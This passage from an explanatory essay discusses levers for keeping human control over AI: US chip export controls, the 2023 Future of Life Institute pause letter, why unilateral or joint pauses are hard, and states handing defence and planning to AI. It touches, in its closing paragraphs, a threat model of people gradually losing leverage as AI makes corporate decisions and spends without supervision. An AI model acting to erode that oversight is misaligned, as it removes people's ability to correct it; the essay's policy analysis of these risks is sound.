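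But the American government holds this control and has used it against a foreign competitor. Chinese developers also make some of the best open-weight models, so the controls could weaken the alternative that protects ordinary customers from the leading American companies. Chip controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and each success would weaken American control over the supply. Mohseni therefore recommends asking who benefits from control over computing as well as whether it makes AI safer.

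Developers can also stop training more powerful models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading developers announced such a pause.

If one company paused training alone, it would probably delay progress only a little. Its rivals would keep training, and its own researchers might keep working on the methods that the delayed model will use. The company would also bear most of the cost, because customers who want the best model could buy it from someone else. A pause by every leading developer would presumably cause a much longer delay, but the last one to agree could gain a great deal by continuing to train.

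States have the same problem on a larger scale. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that keep people in charge of defence and planning to fall behind those that hand more of this work to AI. A government might want everyone to slow down but still refuse to go first, because it can't easily tell whether a rival has done the same, and being wrong could be disastrous. Chips make this a little easier to check, since large data centres are hard to hide and their chips come from a few factories.

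A joint pause also does harm when it works. If AI would have found a treatment for a disease, some patients die waiting for it. Governments lose tax revenue, and the electricians lose overtime. These losses are immediate and the people who suffer them can complain, while the leverage that a pause preserves is hard to see.

People's leverage over AI would be easier to see if someone measured it. Mohseni suggests tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people, not just what AI can do. Kulveit and colleagues would add the share of big corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision. A treaty could tie a pause to figures like these. Governments would have to agree to it while they still had reason to listen to the people it was meant to protect, and some would be giving up the chance to need those people less.
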